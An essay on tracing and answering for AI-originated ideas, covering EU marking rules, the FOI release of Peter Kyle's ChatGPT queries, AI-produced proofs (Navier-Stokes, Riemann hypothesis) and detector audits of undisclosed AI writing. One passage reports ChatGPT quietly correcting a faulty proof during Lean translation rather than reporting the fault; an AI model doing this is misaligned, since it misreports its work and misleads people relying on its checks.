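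Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act now requires developers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format so that it can be detected as artificial, as far as this is technically feasible. The duty does not apply to tools that only help with standard editing or leave the user's input substantially unchanged. Unlike the label for readers in Article 50(4), this mark is for software to detect, and developers must add it even if an editor reviews the output.

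These marks are all attached to a file or a particular sequence of words. Once a columnist has put a chatbot's argument into her own words, neither the marks nor AI detectors will show that it came from AI. The EU's duty therefore does very little to identify ideas that originated with AI, however well the developers comply.

### Published prompts, transcripts and narrations

A transcript is much better evidence of where an idea came from, because it preserves the order in which things were said. If the biologist published her conversation about the failed drug, readers could see whether she or the chatbot had mentioned gut bacteria first. They could also see how much of the hypothesis was already in her question. "Why might this drug fail in people?" leaves nearly all of it to the model, whereas "Could something in the gut be breaking it down?" contains most of it.

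Even a single prompt can be informative. Anthropic's July 2026 description of its attacks on cryptographic schemes included a prompt reminding the model that the researchers were not after "low hanging fruit". The researchers were asking for a harder result without suggesting how to get one. A disclosure that they had used AI would not have revealed this division of labour.

Readers see only the transcripts an author chooses to publish. She could ask a chatbot the same question in ten conversations and publish the one in which she seems most original. She might also have picked up the idea in an earlier chat and then presented it as her own in the published one. And a transcript doesn't record her thinking outside the chat, which may be when she turned a vague suggestion into a usable hypothesis.

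A narration is a model's account of how it reached a result. OpenAI released one with its ten mathematical results. The narration was based on reasoning traces, but OpenAI did not publish the traces, the prompts, or the number of problems on which the model had failed. A narration may help a mathematician follow the proof, but like any account written afterwards, it is limited as evidence of origin, because outsiders cannot compare it with the traces.

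### The release of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT queries

In the cases above, the person who used the AI decides whether to release the record. Freedom of information law can take that decision away from officials, because it lets anyone request information that a public body holds, subject to exemptions.

Peter Kyle, then secretary of state at Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, had said publicly that he used ChatGPT in his job. On 14 January 2025 his department received a request for his entire ChatGPT history. According to the department's *FOI2025-00038* (2025), the requester argued that the history was government information even if the account was Kyle's own. The department withheld the history on 11 February.

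The department at first refused a request from Chris Stokel-Walker, a journalist writing for New Scientist, because the history would include personal conversations, according to Law Society of Ireland's *FOI act could cover use of AI tools* (2025). It agreed once he asked only for queries entered "in an official capacity", as London Freelance's *What’s been advising government on ‘AI’ policy?* recounts. New Scientist published its story in March.

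Kyle asked ChatGPT why small and medium-sized businesses were slow to adopt AI, and it listed ten barriers, including possible worries about legal and ethical problems (Villegas, 2025, *Technology secretary turns to AI for advice, FOI reveals*). The Independent's *Tech secretary asks ChatGPT for policy advice* reported that he also asked for definitions of "quantum" and "digital inclusion", and for podcasts on which he could reach a wide audience. He began the podcast question by giving his job title, so it would have been hard for him to call it private.

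The question about small businesses matters most, because a minister's view of why firms are slow to adopt AI affects which remedies he considers. He may pay for training if he thinks they lack skills, or clarify the law if he thinks they fear lawsuits. ChatGPT probably assembled its ten barriers from familiar commentary, but it still selected and ordered them for the minister responsible. London Freelance also asked whether Kyle should have declared a conflict of interest, since he was consulting ChatGPT about how to expand the market for products like it.

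But the records cover only the first step from chatbot to policy. They do not show whether Kyle used the list, whether his officials had already told him the same things, or whether any of the ten points reached a speech or a bill. To find out, someone would have to request the department's later briefings and drafts and compare them with the list. Even a match would prove little if the point was already common in Whitehall.

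The release was one department's decision, so it does not bind other public bodies. It also fits poorly with earlier refusals to release ministers' search histories. According to The New World's *Will this stop politicians from using AI?*, those requests failed because a search was held not to produce new information. A chatbot's answer is new text, and London Freelance concluded that a chat now has the same status as an exchange of emails. The distinction between searches and chats is becoming harder to draw, because search engines now answer many queries with AI-written summaries.

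Others soon tried to widen access. The Scottish Government's *Scottish Ministers usage of ChatGPT* (2025) concerns a request for every question that Scottish ministers had put to ChatGPT since the start of 2024, with the answers and the ministers' names. The requester asked for a review of the government's first response, which presumably fell short of the full list. In April 2025 the Scottish Government (2025) told another requester that it had sent officials and ministers no guidance or correspondence about ChatGPT since the Kyle story. In Ireland, lawyers at Mason Hayes & Curran thought that officials' use of such tools could come under the Irish act. None of this binds other governments, and a requester's chances still depend heavily on how narrowly she words the request.

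### From a chat to a published column

The column about free buses shows how easily the record of an idea disappears, even when nobody is trying to hide it.

| Stage | Records at that point | What happens to them |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot suggests that service cuts could hurt the poorest riders | Chat log; perhaps a watermark in the answer | The log survives unless the columnist or the company deletes it |
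| She puts the argument into her notes in her own words | Edit history of the notes | The watermark disappears when she rewords the answer |
| She writes the column | Edit history of the draft | The history correctly shows her typing every sentence, with no sign of the chatbot |
| She emails the column to her editor | The text and anything she adds about its origin | The log and edit histories stay in her own accounts |
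| The newspaper edits and publishes it | Internal versions; perhaps a C2PA signature | The signature covers only what the newspaper knows |
| Other writers repeat the argument | Perhaps a link to the column | The signature stays with the original file |

The chat log was the only record of where the argument came from, and it stayed in the columnist's account. An editor who wants the log has to ask for it when the column arrives, because it may no longer exist a few months later. Freedom of information law would not help, because a privately owned newspaper is not a public body. If an official at the transit agency had asked the same chatbot the same question for a briefing, a reporter could at least have requested the log.

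### Privacy, sources and very long logs

A chat log shows much more than where an argument came from. People ask chatbots about their health and marriages from the account they use for work, so Kyle's department had a fair reason not to release his whole history. Limiting the request to official queries dealt with most of the problem, but someone in government then had to decide which queries were official. Separate work accounts would make that decision easier.

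Reporters have a stronger reason to refuse to keep their AI logs. A reporter who pastes a leaked document into a chatbot creates a copy that a court could demand, and she does not fully control how long it exists. In 2025 a judge in the copyright litigation between The New York Times and OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted. Requiring reporters to keep every log would increase the danger to sources. But opinion columns seldom depend on confidential sources, so a newspaper could ask its columnists to keep their logs and exempt its investigative reporters.

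The New World asked whether the Kyle release would stop politicians from using AI. Some may well become more cautious, and a minister too embarrassed to ask what "quantum" means may not find out, which is a real loss. Others might move to private accounts. British freedom of information law also covers official business on those accounts, and it is an offence to destroy requested information to prevent its release, but a minister who deletes his chats before anyone requests them does not commit that offence.

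Selective release is harder to prevent. The department decided which of Kyle's queries were official, and New Scientist decided which were newsworthy. Willison (2025), in *Tips on prompting ChatGPT for UK technology secretary Peter Kyle*, wished that the magazine had published the raw records alongside its highlights. Authors who publish their own transcripts can select even more freely. A newspaper could reduce the problem by asking contributors to submit a hash of the whole log with each column, though a contributor could still leave out a conversation with a different chatbot. The hash would not reveal the log's contents, but in a dispute the contributor could produce the log and the editor could check it against the hash to confirm that it had not been altered.

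Chat logs can be useful even though nobody will read hundreds of pages of them for every column. Few people read laboratory notebooks, but the notebooks were valuable when two companies claimed the same invention. An editor who only wants to know whether the columnist or the chatbot first mentioned service cuts can search the log for the phrase. Logs are harder to check when AI agents work on a research project for days, because people can realistically examine them only with the help of another AI system. That system should quote the passages behind its account of who contributed what, and a person should read those passages in the original log.

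## Can people answer for reasoning they did not produce?

Most journals require the people who sign a paper to answer for all of it. For OpenAI's ten mathematical results, its staff answered for correctness and credited the arguments to a model. Naming the model need not weaken accountability if people can properly answer for reasoning that a machine produced. If they can't, people who sign such work promise more than they can deliver. That would be equally a problem for journals, because journal authors now sign papers whose main ideas came from AI.

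Mathematics allows an unusually clean test, since a computer can check a proof that nobody understands. Someone who answers for a proof has at least four duties:

- Correctness: making sure that the theorem is true and the proof valid.
- Sourcing: finding and crediting the earlier work that the proof relies on.
- Explanation: showing other people why the theorem holds and what the new idea is.
- Correction: replying when someone reports a fault, and fixing it in public.

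### Earlier work missing from the ten results

Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University and the best-known critic of OpenAI's ten results, did not doubt that they were correct. He was "deeply impressed" by the first, a new limit on how tightly spheres can fit together in high-dimensional space. In *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, Miller (2026) objected to the second page of OpenAI's account of how the ideas came together. That page described the first innovation as applying the Mellin transform, a standard tool of analysis, to a family of functions that mathematicians use to study sphere packing. Miller and a collaborator had done the same thing in a 2016 paper, which OpenAI did not cite. When he searched Google for the obvious terms, his paper came up first, though an hour later OpenAI's document had taken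 its place.

In Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Miller said that the omission seemed systematic, though he had stopped reading after page two. He is sure that the model learned the step from his paper, but outsiders can't tell whether it did or worked the step out independently. Even so, a mathematician who reinvents a published step has to cite it once she knows about it, and the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which OpenAI's announcement mentions with respect, asks authors to search for earlier work, which would have taken a minute in this case.

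Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, had a different complaint. A group is "sofic" if simpler, finite structures can approximate it as closely as one likes, and mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic. OpenAI's model found a group that isn't. The proof "relies crucially" on earlier results by Gábor Kun, and by Kun and Andreas Thom, according to HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network that employs Kun. Kun had shown that certain approximations to a group break up into well-connected pieces, and he and Thom had worked out what follows if there is only one piece. The Rényi Institute, where Kun works, says the model's new step was a way to match the separate pieces and extract a single one to which the Kun–Thom theorem applies.

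Fournier-Facio thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in the paper, and he blamed the company's publicity. On 1 August Willison (2026) quoted the original announcement, in which OpenAI claimed that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". That claim is hard to reconcile with a key paper from 2019. Within days OpenAI had replaced the phrase with "long-standing". A spokesperson told Scientific American that the company was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper that week.

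Miller found no contact address on the paper, tried other routes, and had received no reply by 16 August. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that the paper's abstract credits "an internal OpenAI model". A company had taken responsibility for the paper, but a reader who found a fault in it did not know whom to write to. An ordinary journal article avoids this by naming a corresponding author.

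Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* reports that Thom asked whether his private ChatGPT conversations had entered the training data behind the non-sofic proof, and that he considers the answer he got misleading. OpenAI had not responded publicly. A literature search could not show whether a model had learned something from a private chat. Only the company could find out, and even it might not be able to.

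The papers' explanations also varied in quality. One of the ten results, about quantum games that two players play many times, improves a theorem that Henry Yuen proved in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) presumed that the new proof was correct and was pleased that it started where his own had stopped, but he could not see why anyone would have thought of the approach. The write-up contained pages of routine preparation and then introduced the crucial step in its fourth section as if it were obvious. Yuen questioned ChatGPT about it for an hour and came away frustrated, and he wrote that the Lean proof gave him no understanding at all.

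Experts did not produce the AI-generated argument for a non-sofic group, but within months they understood it well enough to extend it. According to MathWorld, Kun and Thom have strengthened part of the argument, Fournier-Facio has built another non-sofic group with further properties, and Thom has reworked a different AI-generated argument into a new result. Two of the three, however, had already proved the theorem that the original argument depended on.

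### Who gets credit for Navier-Stokes

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The company credited the proof to an internal system. About 10,000 AI agents found it 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean.

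OpenAI's staff helped direct the work. They gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents. When some agents unexpectedly solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, the staff moved other agents to Navier-Stokes and showed them the solution. They also used Codex to pass the best insights between groups. A CRediT statement would list most of this under supervision and resources. The company says the mathematics came from the agents.

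Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed the strategy before OpenAI's agents used it. They had spent years building solutions out of infinitely many layers, each harmless alone, that together make the fluid's speed blow up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but with a force too irregular for the prize problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the remaining step was to make the force smooth. OpenAI's agents did this for Navier-Stokes. Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that they had done it for Euler, with help from several companies' models.

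Charles Fefferman, who wrote the Clay Institute's official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story. Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. OpenAI's announcement names neither Córdoba nor Martínez-Zoroa, although it congratulates Buckmaster and Alpöge and recognises that they were first to solve the Euler problem with a force.

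The two teams also disagreed about how OpenAI chose this route. The company started work on 1 September after hearing a rumour about Buckmaster and Alpöge. Howlett's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reports Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI then used the pair's method to finish the job. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI conceded that the methods were similar but denied using the pair's prompts or proofs. The pair had, however, been using OpenAI's products. OpenAI said in its announcement that "de-identified data derived from their usage" was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. Smithsonian Magazine quotes a firmer denial, that Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way,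 including through training. Both statements could be true if the doubt concerns older conversations, but outsiders cannot check either.

A mathematician may forget where she first heard an idea, but colleagues can ask her, and they can often work out whose seminar she attended. OpenAI could not say definitively where its model's idea came from. This limits how far anyone can answer for the sources of reasoning they did not produce. It may also change how mathematicians behave. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) asked whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. Terence Tao, in a remark that Willison (2026) reposted, feared that mathematicians now have reason to stop sharing promising research directions altogether.

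The Clay Mathematics Institute's prize rules deal with earlier work better than author lists do. Under its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), nobody can submit a solution directly. The institute considers a solution only after a refereed outlet has published it, at least two years have passed and mathematicians around the world generally accept it. It then gives "special attention" to whether the solution depends crucially on insights published earlier. If so, the institute may honour the earlier work in the prize citation or recommend that its author share the award. If it can't settle the attribution, it may award nothing.

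OpenAI does not intend to claim the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize for the Navier-Stokes problem. On a social network for mathematicians, theHigherGeometer (2026) imagined the prize going to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, because the institute can't give it to an AI. The rules do refer to prizewinners as persons. But they provide for adding earlier authors to an award, so only a generous reading would let those two receive the whole prize, and only the institute could adopt that reading. The institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) says only that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that the institute's process was "deliberately unhurried".

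Lean has checked a proof of the theorem, so the theorem is correct, but this does not show that OpenAI's written proof is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show how a written proof can be wrong even when Lean accepts a translation of it. They start with a small example, in which they asked ChatGPT for a Lean version of a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². ChatGPT instead used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a proof that Lean accepted.

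Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, whereas the closest Lean theorem needs five, so the computer checked a weaker statement. Elsewhere, both a bound on pressure and the argument for it differ from the Lean version. They reasonably argue that the paper needs ordinary peer review, though they do not claim that it contains an error. A mathematician who reused the lemma would be relying on something that neither Lean nor a referee has checked.

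Speed makes it harder for people to answer for reasoning they did not produce. Computational Complexity (2026) observed that mathematicians now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up so that others can follow it. Buckmaster held back one result because the Lean check was unfinished, but he published a paper he called "AI slop", with an apology, after word of the work had reached OpenAI. Human authors can evidently also fail to explain a proof, even after a year on the problem.

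### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody has read

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from its expected value. Alpöge announced his proof with Claude on 20 November by releasing a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that there is no paper because the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages.

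The note, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, is unusually specific about who did what. Alpöge had a plan to combine two quite different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided the project to the right full-scale equivalent. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His main example concerns theta lifts, which carry functions from one mathematical setting to another. The proof needed a chain of them, and Claude proposed a chain of length √X for a sum of length X. The note's timeline also credits a competitor of Alpöge's employer, since it begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October. It ends with the finished proof on 16 November.

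A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors, and two separate tools confirmed that his theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement. Lean's official checker and several independent ones, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. The checkers used an inert copy so that malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere.

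*Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, reports that Claude wrote one of the checkers, con-leche. This would be a serious weakness if con-leche were the only check. But con-leche comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, and other checkers written by third parties gave the same result.

On the day the proof was announced, the Association for Human Mathematics said in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody could "reasonably claim to be responsible for, or even to understand" the proof. It added that no mathematician could confirm with full certainty that the proof was correct, and that this way of producing proofs seemed designed to excuse people from responsibility for scientific work.

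The complaint about certainty became much weaker the next day, because the checks were more thorough than any referee's reading of a long paper. The association is right about understanding, at least for now. Its claim about responsibility is harder to assess. Alpöge put his name to the result, described his own part and can answer questions about the strategy. The head of a large laboratory also puts her name to analyses that she could not repeat herself. But somebody in her laboratory can explain each of them, while nobody can yet explain most of Alpöge's 17 million lines.

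The same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft in which Alessandro Masullo, working without AI, tried to prove the same theorem. Torres recounts that about eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems in the draft, which they had found with the help of AI models. Masullo had produced the reasoning himself and can explain what he meant by every line, but that did not make it correct. Readers could locate the faults because the draft was in a form they could read.

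In *黎曼猜想被AI证明了？*, a Chinese science news report (韩, 2026), James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, said that proof and understanding used to come together but no longer do. He had thought he cared about headline results, but found that he cared about the understanding that came with them. In his view, AI did the last small part of work that mathematicians had mostly done already. Shing-Tung Yau, another Fields medallist, told the same reporter that the main credit usually belongs to whoever directs the AI, and that he expected people to understand the whole proof within five years.

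The Clay Mathematics Institute took a similar position on 4 December in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). It called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance", but expected the path to "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous. It defended the principles behind its rules, which concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". The two-year wait has not begun, because the rules first require a refereed publication.

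### Which duties each case met

| Duty | Ten results | Navier-Stokes | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Met, through Lean | Met for the theorem; the written proof still needs review | Met, through several independent checkers |
| Sourcing | Partly met; the paper credits some earlier work, but OpenAI missed a 2016 paper that a simple search finds | Partly met; the announcement credits the rival team but omits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa | Barely begun; the note names some starting points, but no paper traces the rest |
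| Explanation | Partly met; Yuen found the key step buried | Partly met; the paper's reasons are not always the ones Lean checked | Not met |
| Correction | Partly met; OpenAI reworded its announcement but had not answered Miller two weeks later | Unclear; OpenAI answered the accusations, but outsiders cannot verify its answers | Hardly tested, though readers know whom to ask |

OpenAI's division of labour works very well for correctness. People can vouch for a theorem without having found or even read the proof, because they are vouching for the checks. But correctness is the only one of the four duties that OpenAI expressly accepted. Sourcing required somebody to search the literature, and explanation required somebody to learn the argument, though neither person had to have produced it. Outside experts did some of this work for the non-sofic group without having signed anything, which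 was useful to mathematics, but OpenAI's arrangement deserves no credit for it.

The cases also give some support to the view that only people can be authors, because it requires identifiable people to answer for the whole work, including the duties that a proof checker does not cover. But the cases do not support the stronger idea that only the person who thought of an argument can answer for it.

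### Columns and news reports

A mathematician can vouch for a proof he doesn't understand if a proof checker has verified it, but journalism has no such tool for arguments. An editor can verify a quotation or a budget figure without following the argument around it. To judge whether free buses would hurt the poorest riders, though, she or the columnist has to understand how fares, service and income are connected. A columnist who doesn't understand this can repeat the argument but can't vouch for it.

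The columnist in the earlier example did understand the argument the chatbot gave her, so she could answer for it almost as well as for one of her own. Sourcing it would be harder. The chatbot may have taken the point from a transit researcher's report, and she would have to look for that report, much as OpenAI should have looked for Miller's paper. If she didn't, few readers would notice, because an opinion page has no reference list where a missing name would stand out.

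Newspapers have an advantage in correcting errors, because a reader who spots a wrong figure usually knows where to complain and most newspapers have a regular place for corrections. But they correct facts far more readily than reasoning. If the figures are right but the conclusion doesn't follow from them, the usual remedy is a letter to the editor.

The Navier-Stokes mismatches show a risk for editors who use a second AI system to check what a first one wrote. If an editor asks a chatbot to verify a column's claim that free fares would hurt the poorest riders, it might return good evidence that free fares would cost the agency money. That is a weaker claim, so the column could still be wrong. ChatGPT did much the same when it repaired the faulty proof instead of reporting the fault. Editors have to make sure that the system checked the claim in the column.

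Further cases could settle much of this. In October OpenAI released 377 more mathematical results, most of them from a single prompt, according to Torres. Mathematicians could compare a sample with human papers from the same fields, count the missing sources in each, and record how long the signers took to answer questions and fix mistakes. If the AI-generated papers did no worse, it would be hard to maintain that people must produce reasoning to answer for it. If Yau's five years pass and people still can't explain why the Riemann proof works, the association's objection will look much stronger.

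An experiment would be more informative for journalism. Researchers could give some columnists a chatbot's argument to develop and have others develop their own, with the same time and documents. An expert who did not know which columnists had used the chatbot's argument would then question them all about weaknesses in their columns. If those with borrowed arguments defended and corrected their columns as well as the others did, an editor could establish accountability without asking where an argument came from, though readers might still want to know for other reasons. If they did worse, an argument's origin would also be evidence of how well the columnist can answer for it.

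## Do authors and newsrooms disclose their use of AI?

Rules on disclosing AI use inform readers only if people follow them. To measure compliance, researchers need to know how many authors disclosed using AI and how many used it. They can count disclosures, but they have to estimate actual use from surveys or from the wording of the texts. Estimates for scientific papers published in the same year can differ by a factor of four.

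### The audit of American newspapers

Russell and colleagues audited 186,507 articles published online by 1,528 American newspapers between 15 June and 15 September 2025. The detector Pangram labelled 5.2 percent of them AI-generated and 3.9 percent a mixture of human and AI writing, or about 9 percent in all.

Pangram flagged 1.7 percent of articles at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 percent at smaller ones. Counting every newspaper equally, however many articles it published, narrows the gap to 5.0 versus 8.5 percent. The circulation figures are rough, since they mostly date from 2019 and cover only about half the articles. The share flagged also varied widely by subject and language. Pangram flagged 27.7 percent of weather reports but 5.2 percent of articles on crime and law, and 31 percent of articles in languages other than English, most of them Spanish.

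A second collection contained 44,803 opinion pieces from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal. The share flagged for AI use rose from 0.1 percent in 2022 to 3.4 percent in 2025. In the summer of 2025 it was 4.6 percent, compared with 0.7 percent of news articles in the same papers. Most of the writers were guests, such as politicians, executives and scientists, and regular columnists were hardly ever flagged. This suggests that the columnists write their own sentences, but they could still be getting arguments from AI.

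Russell and colleagues manually checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven disclosed the use of AI. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed it and two banned it, so most of the writers who did not disclose AI use were not breaking any published rule.

These figures changed between versions of the study. The first preprint reported five disclosures in 100 articles, and seven newspapers with a public AI policy, according to Maryland Today's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed*. The abstract that Russell and colleagues published at the ACL conference in July 2026 still reports five in 100, and adds a check of the articles' accuracy. The latest revision reports seven disclosures in 200 articles. All versions give the same 9 percent figure for AI use.

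The change from 5 to 3.5 percent means little, because a sample of 100 is small. The usual 95 percent range contains every true rate p that is close enough to the 5 percent in the sample:

|0.05 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/100)

The square root is the typical distance between the disclosure rate in a sample of 100 and the true rate, p. Solving for p gives a range of roughly 2 to 11 percent. If the true rate were 2 percent, about one sample in twenty would contain five or more disclosures, and if it were 11 percent, about one in thirty would contain five or fewer. For seven disclosures in 200 articles, the range is 1.7 to 7 percent. Even at 11 percent, the top of the first range, nearly nine in ten flagged articles would have carried no disclosure.

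Failure to disclose AI use would matter less if editors had checked the articles properly. In the accuracy check, 41 of 100 articles that Pangram labelled AI-generated contained at least one invented or false claim, such as a fabricated quotation, compared with five of 100 that it labelled human-written. Some of that difference may arise because AI text is more common at small newspapers, which have fewer editors to catch mistakes in any article. But it seems unlikely that many of the 41 articles had the kind of review that the EU accepts in place of a label.

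Four of the study's eight authors, including a company co-founder, work for Pangram, which makes the detector, according to Maryland Today. The company benefits if people believe that hidden AI text is common. Two checks reduce this concern. Russell and colleagues ran 1,000 of the articles through a rival detector, GPTZero, which agreed on 490 of the 500 that Pangram had called human and 392 of the 500 it had called AI. They also found that Pangram had flagged only five of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when hardly anyone had a chatbot to write with. A detector that exaggerated AI use in general would have flagged many more.

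### How detectors work and how to correct for their errors

A detector such as Pangram is a neural network trained on many examples of human and AI writing. It learns how wording differs between the two and uses those patterns to score new texts. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), by a group of editors who used Pangram on submissions to the journal *Organization Science*, explains that it divides a text into passages of about 400 words and scores each one separately. Its makers trained it to avoid wrongly flagging human texts, even if that meant missing more AI text. The editors cite an independent test in which it wrongly flagged fewer than one human text in 1,000 and missed between 0.5 and 4 percent of AI texts. The AI texts came from models of early to mid-2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, so the test is weaker evidence of how well detectors handle current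 models.

Detectors do worse outside such tests. Authors can paraphrase AI text to disguise it, and a light edit may leave too little trace to notice. Translation can also hide AI text. When Russell and colleagues had a model translate 300 articles into other languages, Pangram's scores fell by 13 percent on average. A detector also can't tell whether a model wrote a passage from scratch, translated it or tidied it up, even though these are very different uses to leave undisclosed.

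Anyone who knows a detector's error rates can correct for them. The flagged share consists of the AI texts that the detector catches plus the human texts that it wrongly flags. Rearranging that sum gives:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

*Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used another detector, Originality.AI, to check 7,251 articles from the medical journal *JAMA Network Open*. The detector flagged 11.3 percent of the articles published in March 2025. It flagged between 0 and 2.2 percent a month of those published before chatbots became popular, so a false positive rate of 1 percent is a fair guess. If the detector catches 90 percent of AI-assisted papers, the true share for March 2025 is (0.113 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or 11.6 percent.

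But a detection rate of 90 percent may be far too high. Fifteen of the articles disclosed that a language model had helped with the writing, and the detector flagged only six of them. With a detection rate of 40 percent, the same calculation gives a true share of 26 percent. Fifteen articles are too few to establish the detection rate, and some of their authors may have used AI for less than a tenth of the text, the minimum the detector is meant to notice. The true share therefore depends a good deal on whether light editing counts as AI use.

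Correcting for detector errors casts less doubt on the newspaper figure. Pangram flagged 0.7 percent of news articles in the three national papers, so its false positive rate on such articles can't be much above 0.7 percent, even if no reporter there used AI. Assuming a false positive rate of 0.1 percent and a detection rate of 90 percent, the figure for all newspapers rises from 9.1 to 10 percent.

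Even an accurate detector can lead to false accusations against individual writers. Suppose 100 of 10,000 opinion pieces contain AI text. A detector with the same error rates would catch 90 of them and wrongly flag about ten of the 9,900 human-written ones, so about one in ten flagged pieces would be human-written. Gartenberg and colleagues therefore report only overall trends.

### What scientists tell medical journals

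The publishers of two large groups of medical journals ask every author about AI at submission. In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues counted the answers at 13 JAMA Network journals. Authors declared AI use in 2.7 percent of 82,829 manuscripts, and the share rose from 1.6 percent in September 2023 to 4.2 percent in May 2025. In a later research letter, the team extended the count to October 2025 and found declared AI use in 3.3 percent of more than 105,000 manuscripts.

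BMJ Group made disclosure of AI use compulsory in April 2024. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) found that 5.7 percent of 25,114 manuscripts disclosed AI use, whereas earlier studies suggested that between 28 and 76 percent of researchers used it. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap between use and disclosure, because researchers who report using AI in a survey may not have used it on the manuscript they submitted.

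Authors mostly disclosed using AI for help with language. An earlier summary of the BMJ study, *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, reports that 87 percent of those who disclosed AI had used it to improve their writing, and 3 percent to collect or analyse data. Neither that summary nor the JAMA Network one mentions hypotheses or research questions. Few authors may have got ideas from AI in 2024, or they may not have thought ideas needed to be declared.

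Comparing disclosures with signs of AI in the same papers avoids the problem with surveys. Wolfrath and colleagues' detector flagged 195 *JAMA Network Open* articles, of which six (3.1 percent) disclosed AI help with writing. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, by Evanko and Di Natale, found AI text in 23 percent of the abstracts submitted in 2024 to ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research. Fewer than a quarter of authors at those journals disclosed their use of AI, according to a *Nature* report quoted by Price (2025) in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* found a statement in 51 of 2,046 published articles, a rate similar to that of the JAMA Network submissions.

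### Estimating AI use from word counts

Researchers can also estimate AI use without a detector, by counting words that language models favour. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) used 379 such words, from "delves" to ordinary ones like "these". For each word, they measured the share of biomedical papers that contained it in each month from 2018 to 2022, then extended the straight-line trend to predict what the share would have been in 2025 without AI.

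On that prediction, 33 percent of abstracts in December 2025 should have contained "these", but 50 percent did. A marker word works as a crude detector, here with a false positive rate of 33 percent, so the correction formula applies to it too. Nobody knows the detection rate, the share of AI-assisted abstracts that contain "these", but it can't exceed 100 percent. Using 100 percent gives the lowest estimate, (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), so at least 25 percent of the abstracts were AI-assisted.

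Holzwarth and colleagues then counted papers that contained any of a large set of marker words. Nearly every AI-assisted paper contains at least one of these words, so the method detects close to 100 percent of such papers, and its minimum estimate should be close to the true share. By this method, 77 percent of biomedical papers in 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing, and the share for December was 89 percent.

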